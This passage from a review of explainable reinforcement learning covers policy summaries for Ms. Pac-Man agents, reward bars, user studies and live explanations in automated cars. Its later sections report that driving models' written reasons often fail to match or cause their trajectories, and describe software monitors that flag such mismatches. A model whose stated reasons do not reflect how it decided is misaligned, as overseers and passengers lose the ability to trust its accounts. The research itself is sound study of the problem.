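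Under the spacing rule, a state with an importance of 3 can enter a half-empty summary and block one with an importance of 8 that comes 20 decisions later. Huber and colleagues avoided this by recording the agent first, then sorting all the states by importance and adding them from the top of the list.

Another weakness is repetition, because a viewer learns little more from five similar ghost chases than from one. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Suppose a summary with room for three clips contains ghost chases with importances of 9 and 8 and a power pill with an importance of 4. A new chase has an importance of 8.5 and most resembles the one at 8. The basic algorithm would drop the power pill and show three chases, while the variant would replace the chase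 at 8 and keep the power pill.

The variant needs a way to measure how similar two states are. Huber and colleagues compared the states' raw pixels and treated them as too similar if they were closer than 97 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. This removed obvious duplicates. However, a ghost covers only a small part of the screen, so two states can have nearly the same pixels and still present the agent with different problems.

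### Comparing the best action with the worst or the second-best

Huber and colleagues also changed the importance rule. They replaced the lowest Q-value with the second-highest, which can reverse the ranking of two states:

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0, 4.9, 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Two | 5.0, 3.0, 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Best minus worst gives a higher score to state one, where one action is terrible but two are good, while best minus second-best gives a higher score to state two, where only one action is good.

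The original rule worked in Amir and Amir's version of Pac-Man, which had at most four moves. The Atari version has nine actions, and some do the same thing in many states. Huber and colleagues checked how often their agents chose each action and found that two of the three clearly avoided some. If an agent has hardly tried an action, it has little basis for that action's Q-value, which may be arbitrarily low. Subtracting that value would make a state look important because of an action the agent would never take.

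The newer rule can fail when two actions have the same effect, as "left" and "up-left" do in a horizontal corridor. If those are the top two actions in state one and the third would take Pac-Man into a ghost, the choice of direction matters a great deal, but the rule gives the state an importance of only 0.1. Grouping actions with the same effect before subtracting would raise that importance to at least 4.0 − 0.1 = 3.9.

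### Did the selected clips help?

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents with each kind of summary.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If 60 per cent of choices were correct with random clips, for example, about 78 per cent would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high as with the opening clips, which were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early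 on, and participants often counted this as a flaw. Someone who watches a recording from the beginning until they run out of time could make the same mistake.

The advantage over random clips was significant for only one pair of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage appeared for all three pairs. In the same experiment, the diversity variant did better than basic HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games (p = 0.007), but made no clear difference for the other two.

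When people explained their choices for the hardest pair, they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Random summaries could differ between participants, but each agent seems to have had only one diverse summary, so the diverse variant's success on this pair may depend on that clip. Making several diverse summaries from separate recordings would show whether diversity helps in general.

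People judged poorly how much the summaries had helped them. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

A summary can also be designed to help viewers predict what an agent will do in situations it doesn't show. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) selected examples using two models of how people might generalise from them. In one, people infer the agent's goals and then work out how it would pursue them. In the other, they expect it to act as it did in similar situations. In most of the computer simulations, a summary worked best when the same model was used to select the examples and to simulate the viewer. In a study of 147 people,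 participants reasoned differently in different settings, and matching the summary to their reasoning sometimes helped. Choosing dramatic moments may therefore suit someone comparing two agents better than someone trying to predict ordinary behaviour.

### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Holding a moment still gives viewers time to read more than a patch of highlighting. One option is reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by type of reward:

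$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent expects after taking action $a$. A display usually draws each part as a bar. In an invented Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent expects the following rewards:

| Action | Pellets | Power pills | Blue ghosts | Dying | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 8 | −6 | 5 |

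The agent prefers left by 3 overall, but only the parts show that it is giving up 7 from blue ghosts to get 6 more from pellets and power pills and 4 less danger.

To get these numbers, developers train the agent to estimate each type of reward separately, and it chooses the action whose estimates have the highest sum. The bars therefore show quantities that determine the choice, whereas a saliency map is calculated afterwards and may not reflect how the agent made it. But the bars don't show which objects on the screen led to each estimate, and developers have to build the separate estimates into the agent before training it.

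### Fourteen decisions with minutes for each

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 students with no background in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the agent's actions.

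For each of 14 decisions, each participant looked at the game, predicted what the agent would attack, and then saw its choice and any explanation. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. In the Ms. Pac-Man videos, a map applies for about 0.13 seconds.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The paper reports no test of the combination against either explanation alone, so this result doesn't show that people need both. Across all groups, participants who saw bars did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps produced the marginal result mentioned earlier.

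The bars also revealed a flaw. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, although it seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative. It had sometimes acted at random during training, and its estimates still included the penalties from those accidents. Eight participants noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. On three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, while control participants used simpler rules that happened to work.

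The combined display was also slow to read. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time, relative to the control group, than maps alone and bars alone added together. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together. A still picture gives people more time, but designers may then add more than people can use.

### Reward bars and stills tested together

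Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars, which they expected to be easier to understand than saliency maps. They replaced video with stills because the bars take time to read and each set applies to only one state. The earlier Ms. Pac-Man study had suggested that moving video makes local explanations harder to follow.

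After screening, 127 participants remained in the experiment with a highway-driving game and 159 in the one with Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant saw either important moments or randomly chosen ones, with or without reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, they decided which one the agent preferred or whether the agent was indifferent.

Reward bars helped in both games. In the driving game, both groups with bars did better than both groups without them (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018), and in Ms. Pac-Man the differences were larger (p < 0.001). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random selection in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the driving game. With bars, the choice of moments made no significant overall difference in either game.

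The groups with bars saw one frozen frame for each moment, but the groups without bars saw a short video that included the ten states before and after it. Because the explanation and the format changed together, these results don't show that stills are better than video. The stills may have helped by giving people time, or they may have removed useful context, in which case the bars helped even more than the results suggest. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same clip, freeze it at the same decision for the same time, and add bars for only half the participants.

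The task also favoured the bars, because participants had to say which reward an agent preferred and the bars displayed the expected rewards directly. For the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the researchers even used Q-values, along with the agents' behaviour, to decide the right answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well. The results don't show whether bars would help someone predict a turn or notice that an agent had overlooked a ghost.

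The paper also suggests that combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS helps when an agent's preferences are close, but the evidence is weak. When an agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to pellets, 31 per cent of people who saw both answered correctly, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw bars on random moments. Both figures are below the 33 per cent or so expected from guessing, since each question had three possible answers.

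Freezing a moment also removes the order of events. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) kept that order in a static display for teams of robots by listing which robots did each task and which tasks had to come first. Twenty participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions with this display, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate flowchart for each robot. Both displays were static, so the result supports a clearer layout but doesn't show that stills work better than video. Adding a line of text to a frozen frame, such as "ate the power pill, then turned towards the ghost", could restore some of the sequence.

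### Letting viewers stop and replay

A display can also let viewers set the pace. In *When Learning Is Just a Click Away* (2001), Richard Mayer and Paul Chandler found that students understood an animation about lightning better when they could start each short segment themselves. Stephan Schwan and Roland Riempp reported in *The Cognitive Benefits of Interactive Videos* (2004) that people learned to tie nautical knots faster when they could stop, replay and slow the video.

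In both studies, the animation itself contained the material to learn. Someone watching an agent first has to notice that a decision deserves attention, and by then the video has moved past it. Viewers in the Ms. Pac-Man and StarCraft studies could pause the video, but this did not solve the problem. Controls would probably work better with timeline markers at the important decisions.

Even at quarter speed, each Ms. Pac-Man map lasts only about half a second. Giving each map two seconds would turn one minute of play into 15 minutes of video, so slow motion makes more sense for a few selected clips than for a whole recording. It also would not remove flicker, since the highlighting would make the same jumps more slowly.

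After-action review provides more structure. Military trainers use it to compare what should have happened in an exercise with what did happen, and to ask why. Theresa Mai, Roli Khanna and colleagues adapted it for AI agents in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (2020). Viewers stop at set points, write down what they expect, see what the agent does, study an explanation and record what they have learned. In a later experiment by Khanna and colleagues, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), people who followed this process were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as people who didn't.

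That is encouraging evidence for reviewing an agent in a structured way, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of stopping the video. No study, including work from 2025 and 2026, seems to have tested whether pausing, rewinding or slowing the video helps people read saliency maps over fast footage.

Viewers could also ask for an explanation when they want one. Anderson and colleagues recommend this because explanations seemed unnecessary at four of their 14 decisions, where at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly. Huber and colleagues suggest it to reduce the load on viewers. However, viewers won't ask about a mistake they haven't noticed.

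### What a selection hides

A summary of important moments leaves out most routine behaviour. Someone who sees five narrow escapes may think the agent is always in danger, even if it spends nearly all its time eating pellets safely. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how often each kind of situation occurs.

Some randomly chosen moments would help too. If an agent shows a habit in 40 per cent of its decisions, the chance that none of five random moments will include it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Random selection is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If a mistake affects 1 per cent of decisions, the chance that none of the five will include it is about 95 per cent.

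A crisis that builds slowly is harder to show because its cause may come long before it. Suppose an agent enters a corridor when the Q-values of its best two actions differ by only 0.3, and ghosts trap it there five seconds later. By then, its Q-values might be −9.8, −9.9 and −10.0, because every action leads to death. This hopeless situation scores low under both importance rules, and the earlier choice scores little higher. Even if the algorithm selected the crisis, ten decisions of context would cover only the last 1.3 seconds, which is too short to show how the agent got there.

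The most serious omissions may be errors that the agent rates as unimportant. An agent that hasn't learned to avoid ghosts may give almost the same Q-value to fleeing and to walking into one, so the rule would skip a decision that any player would consider critical. Amir and Amir recognise this problem, especially with poorly trained agents, and suggest combining importance estimates from several agents. This would help only if some of the other agents had learned what the first one missed.

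Events recorded by the game provide a check that doesn't depend on the agent's Q-values. For example, a summary can include the moments before each lost life. To compare two agents, it can also show situations where they would act differently, as Amir and Amir suggest.

Freezing a frame can also hide flicker, because a map that would have jumped to another object 0.13 seconds later looks stable as a still. Before freezing a map, designers should check it with repeated runs or faint noise, and compare it with the maps from neighbouring frames. If the maps disagree without a good reason, designers should flag the disagreement on the display or leave the map out.

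### A plan for a one-minute clip

The following plan for the Ms. Pac-Man agent is illustrative, and nobody has tested it.

The viewer first watches the whole minute without highlighting, to learn what happened and see the routine play. The display then returns to six moments:

| Number | How to choose them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Largest gap between the best action and the next-best action with a different effect, using the diversity rule | Show decisions that the agent considers important |
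| 2 | At random | Explain routine behaviour |
| 1 | Two seconds before a lost life, or a third random moment if there is none | Catch a mistake that the agent may not recognise |

Each moment takes 15 seconds:

| Part | Length | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | 2 seconds | The 15 decisions before the chosen one, at normal speed |
| Prediction | 3 seconds | A frozen frame with no explanation, and the question "Where will it go?" |
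| Explanation | 8 seconds | The same frame with the chosen action, its saliency map and, if available, reward bars for that action and one alternative |
| Outcome | 2 seconds | The next 15 decisions, at normal speed |

The chosen decisions should be at least 31 decisions (about 4.1 seconds) apart so that the clips don't overlap. The video should freeze on a frame where the agent makes a decision. Each moment should have a label with the reason it was chosen, so that viewers don't mistake a rare emergency for normal play.

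The six moments take 90 seconds, so the whole review lasts two and a half minutes. Each explanation stays on screen 60 times as long as a map does in the original video. Viewers should be able to hold the frozen frame longer and replay the lead-in. They should also be able to start the lead-in earlier, because two seconds won't always include the choice that led to the trouble.

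## Explaining while the system is still acting

A viewer reviewing a recording can freeze a decision and study it, but a passenger in a moving car cannot. At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, the scene that an explanation describes is soon behind the car. A live explanation can change what happens only if the person finishes with it in time:

$$t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{display}}+t_{\text{read}}+t_{\text{respond}}\le\frac{d}{v}$$

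Here $d$ is the distance to the last point at which a response would still help, and $v$ is the car's speed.

Reading takes up most of this time. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so ten words take about 2.5 seconds. In the table, the computing time comes from a driving model discussed below, the display time is one refresh of a 60-hertz screen, and the response time is an assumption.

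| Step | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the explanation | 0.10 s | 3 m |
| Display it | 0.02 s | 0.5 m |
| Read ten words | 2.5 s | 76 m |
| Respond | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Total | 4.1 s | 124 m |

The total is too low because it leaves out the time to notice the message and look at it, and it uses reading speeds from studies whose participants weren't also watching a road. Even so, cutting the message from ten words to two would save much more distance (about 60 metres) than computing the explanation instantly (3 metres).

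A driver with 100 metres to respond has 3.3 seconds, enough for a message of about six words. If the car also has to stop within those 100 metres, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 64 metres. The car covers the remaining 36 metres in 1.2 seconds, which is less than the response time alone, so it has to brake without waiting for the driver to read a message.

### Before or after the manoeuvre

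In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages on 64 university students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and one heard nothing.

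Students who heard a reason accepted the system more readily. Those who heard both parts had the most negative feelings, yet they drove over the edge of the road least often, averaging 1.06 times compared with 2.81 for those who heard only "Car is braking". The researchers suggest that the short message made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. However, driving over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures on which the groups differed significantly. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and if the messages had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 6 per cent of the time.

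Koo and colleagues think drivers disliked the combined message because it overloaded them, but they didn't measure workload. Its length may also have made it late, since the alert came only about a second before the braking. At Brysbaert's estimate of 183 words a minute for reading aloud, the seven-word message lasts 2.3 seconds and "Obstacle ahead" lasts 0.7. Drivers may have disliked being told about braking that had already begun.

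Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) directly compared the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now*. Their 32 participants rode in a simulated car that handled all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. The car explained its action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained its plan and asked for permission seven seconds later.

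People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Their trust ratings on a seven-point scale were significantly higher than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). Average trust across the two drives with unprompted explanations did not differ significantly from trust in the silent drive (p = 0.482), so explaining was not enough by itself to raise trust. Workload, rated on a standard questionnaire, was lowest with advance explanations, but the differences between the four drives could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Anxiety hardly differed between the drives (p = 0.666).

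The drives differed in their events as well as in the timing of their explanations. The drive with explanations afterwards included a truck that stopped abruptly ahead, while the one with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle blocking the road, so some of the gap in trust may come from the events. Showing every event with every kind of timing, to different people, would separate the two effects.

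Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review fit the same pattern. Forster and colleagues found in 2017 that announcing an action in speech beforehand raised trust. In 2018, Körber and colleagues explained requests to take over only after the event. This did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they understood the system and its requests better, so it seems a late explanation can still be worth giving if the aim is understanding.

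To give seven seconds' notice, a car travelling at 30 metres a second would also have to announce a manoeuvre 210 metres ahead. That is realistic for a change of route, but not when a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb.

### Driving models that write a reason first

Researchers have been training systems to explain driving in words for some years. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published BDD-X, an early, small collection of explanations that people had written for drivers' behaviour. A model trained on such text learns what people think a driver's reasons were, which may differ from what determines the model's own output.

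Current vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such model, which first writes a reason. A second network then calculates a 6.4-second trajectory using the model's internal record of the images, the car's recent motion and the reason. The trajectory can therefore depend on the reason, but also directly on the images.

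NVIDIA found three common faults in earlier collections of written reasons. Some reasons were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others cited background facts like sunny weather, and some mentioned events that hadn't happened yet, because the people or software writing the reasons had seen the whole clip. To avoid the last fault, NVIDIA's annotators first watch two seconds of video and mark what could influence the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the decision and write a reason that cites what they marked.

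The annotators label reasons only at chosen moments. For a sudden event, this is usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. For a traffic light, it can be the frame in which the light changes, if that comes later. They label a range of frames for slower situations, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes. These moments suit training, but a passenger given a reason half a second before a manoeuvre would still be reading it when the manoeuvre began.

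Once trained, Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason for every input, and NVIDIA leaves reasoning on demand to future work. One complete calculation takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to write a reason of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, but Alpamayo-R1's reasons are short enough to keep it within the usual limit of about 100 milliseconds.

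A passenger couldn't keep up with the model's written reasons. One of NVIDIA's examples, about steering around construction barriers, has 25 words and would take 6.3 seconds to read, nearly as long as the whole planned trajectory. If the model ran ten times a second, it would write about 60 more reasons in that time.

The newest version is even further from live explanation. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a 34-billion-parameter model that nearly fills a data-centre processor's memory, and does not report its latency. NVIDIA recommends the model for labelling recordings, evaluating other models and training smaller ones that can run in a car.

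### Does the reason match the action?

NVIDIA automatically checks whether the model's written reasoning matches its planned trajectory. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and extracts the intended action from the text. The score is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding both agreement and reasoning quality during training raised the average agreement score from 0.62 to 0.85. Rewarding only reasoning quality raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but lowered agreement to 0.53.

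The 0.85 score may be inflated, because the training rewarded the same rule that produced it. Agreement is also a weak test of whether the stated reason is the real one. If the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, but the model is slowing for a red light, the score is still 1.

People judged a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, more strictly. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 of its reasons, each with its trajectory. A reason counted as reliable if the camera images supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the logic made sense. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because the images did not support them. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre, so only 74 of the 150 (49 per cent) were both reliable and consistent with the trajectory.

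The researchers chose scenes for variety, so this is not the rate in ordinary driving. But the failures were concentrated in maneuvers that a passenger might most want explained. Reasons for following the car ahead were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

#### Changing the reason

A direct test of whether the reason affects the trajectory is to change the text and leave everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They might replace an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear. Because any new wording may shift the trajectory slightly, they subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

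$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

$D$ is the distance between two trajectories, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory with the model's own reason, and $a_T$ is the trajectory with the altered reason. In an invented example, reversing the reason moves the trajectory by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing the reason moves it by 0.3 metres, so the change in meaning accounts for 0.2 metres.

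Changes in meaning had little effect compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras should change a car's behavior drastically, though, so an effect that is small by comparison could still matter on the road. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found little effect when it supplied reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either images or the car's recent motion. For Alpamayo 1.5, the reason had no measurable influence.

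Yu and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from VLADriveBench, a set of tests in the CARLA driving simulator, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons shaped its actions but those of another model, ORION, did not. Perhaps simulated images are less like Alpamayo's training data, so it relies more on the text. *CausalDriveBench* found slight support for this in a different model, OpenREAD, whose reasons had a small effect only after the images were removed. Until someone runs both tests on the same scenes, a passenger shouldn't assume that the displayed reason is why the car acted.

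Reasons can still help the model. On difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's predicted trajectories were 12 per cent more accurate than those of a version trained without reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided. Better driving is evidence only of functional reasoning.

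### Highlights, text and speech

Live explanations can be visual. A highlight on the windscreen can mark a cyclist while the viewer keeps looking at the road, with nothing to read. It shows which object is involved but not what the car will do about it. If the highlight comes from a saliency map, it can also flicker, and smoothing it adds a delay. The car here would travel 24 metres during the 0.8-second delay calculated earlier for an agent making 7.5 decisions a second.

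| Format | Time for a message | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | No reading time | Shows where the object is | Doesn't give the reason or the planned action |
| Ten words of text | 2.5 s, or 76 m | The reader can look at it again | Takes the reader's eyes off the road |
| Ten words of speech | 3.3 s, or 98 m | Leaves the eyes free | The listener can't skim or reread it |

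These times favour text over speech, but a driver watching the road may not notice text. Koo and colleagues and Du and colleagues both used speech, so their results are weak evidence about the other formats. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) mentions an experiment in which people trusted the car more when augmented reality marked traffic objects and the car's future actions. None of these studies compares all three formats with the same content and timing.

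A sensible design to test would highlight the obstacle to show where to look, and use two or three spoken words to describe what the car is about to do. The system could give a full sentence once the car has stopped.

### Stepping in now or reviewing later

A person who may need to intervene must know what the car is about to do and whether the car has missed something. Messages must be short, early and rare enough to get attention. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) recommends alerts when the car starts an autonomous manoeuvre, when conditions change substantially, when it asks someone to take over and when a sensor fails. It also cites an on-road study in which people preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous commentary. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) proposes scoring each moment from 0 to 1 for how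 much it needs an explanation. A car could then give explanations only when the score is above some threshold.

A threshold has the same weakness as choosing clips by an agent's own Q-values. If the car's software calculates the score and has failed to detect a pedestrian, the score may stay low and the car may give no explanation. Scores based on separate sensors would be safer.

Software can also check reasons that people have no time to read. Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare each reason with the planned trajectory and flag disagreements. When the reasons were reliable, 27 per cent of the trajectories that didn't match them were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of those that did. The best monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common, and some unsafe trajectories matched their reasons. A monitor like this could prompt the car to slow down or recheck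 its plan, which is faster than asking a passenger to judge the reason.

The car can record everything for later review, including reasons that nobody had time to read. Investigators need the images, the planned trajectory and the reason, each with its exact time, to check them against each other. They also need to know whether the reason was written during the drive or afterwards. When Alpamayo 2 Super labels a recording, it normally receives the path the car went on to take, so its account can draw on information the car didn't have when it acted.

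In experiments by Koo and colleagues and Du and colleagues, advance explanations made people trust and prefer an automated car, and a combined message may have helped drivers stay on the road while the car braked. Neither study tested whether explanations help someone catch the car's mistakes. Du and colleagues' participants never had to take over, and the car's actions were always reasonable, so more trust was appropriate. The same increase in trust could be dangerous if the car were about to make a mistake.

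Testing this would require a simulated car that sometimes makes the wrong decision and sometimes gives a wrong reason for a correct decision. The explanations would pass the test if people took over sooner when the car was wrong, without taking over more often when it was right.
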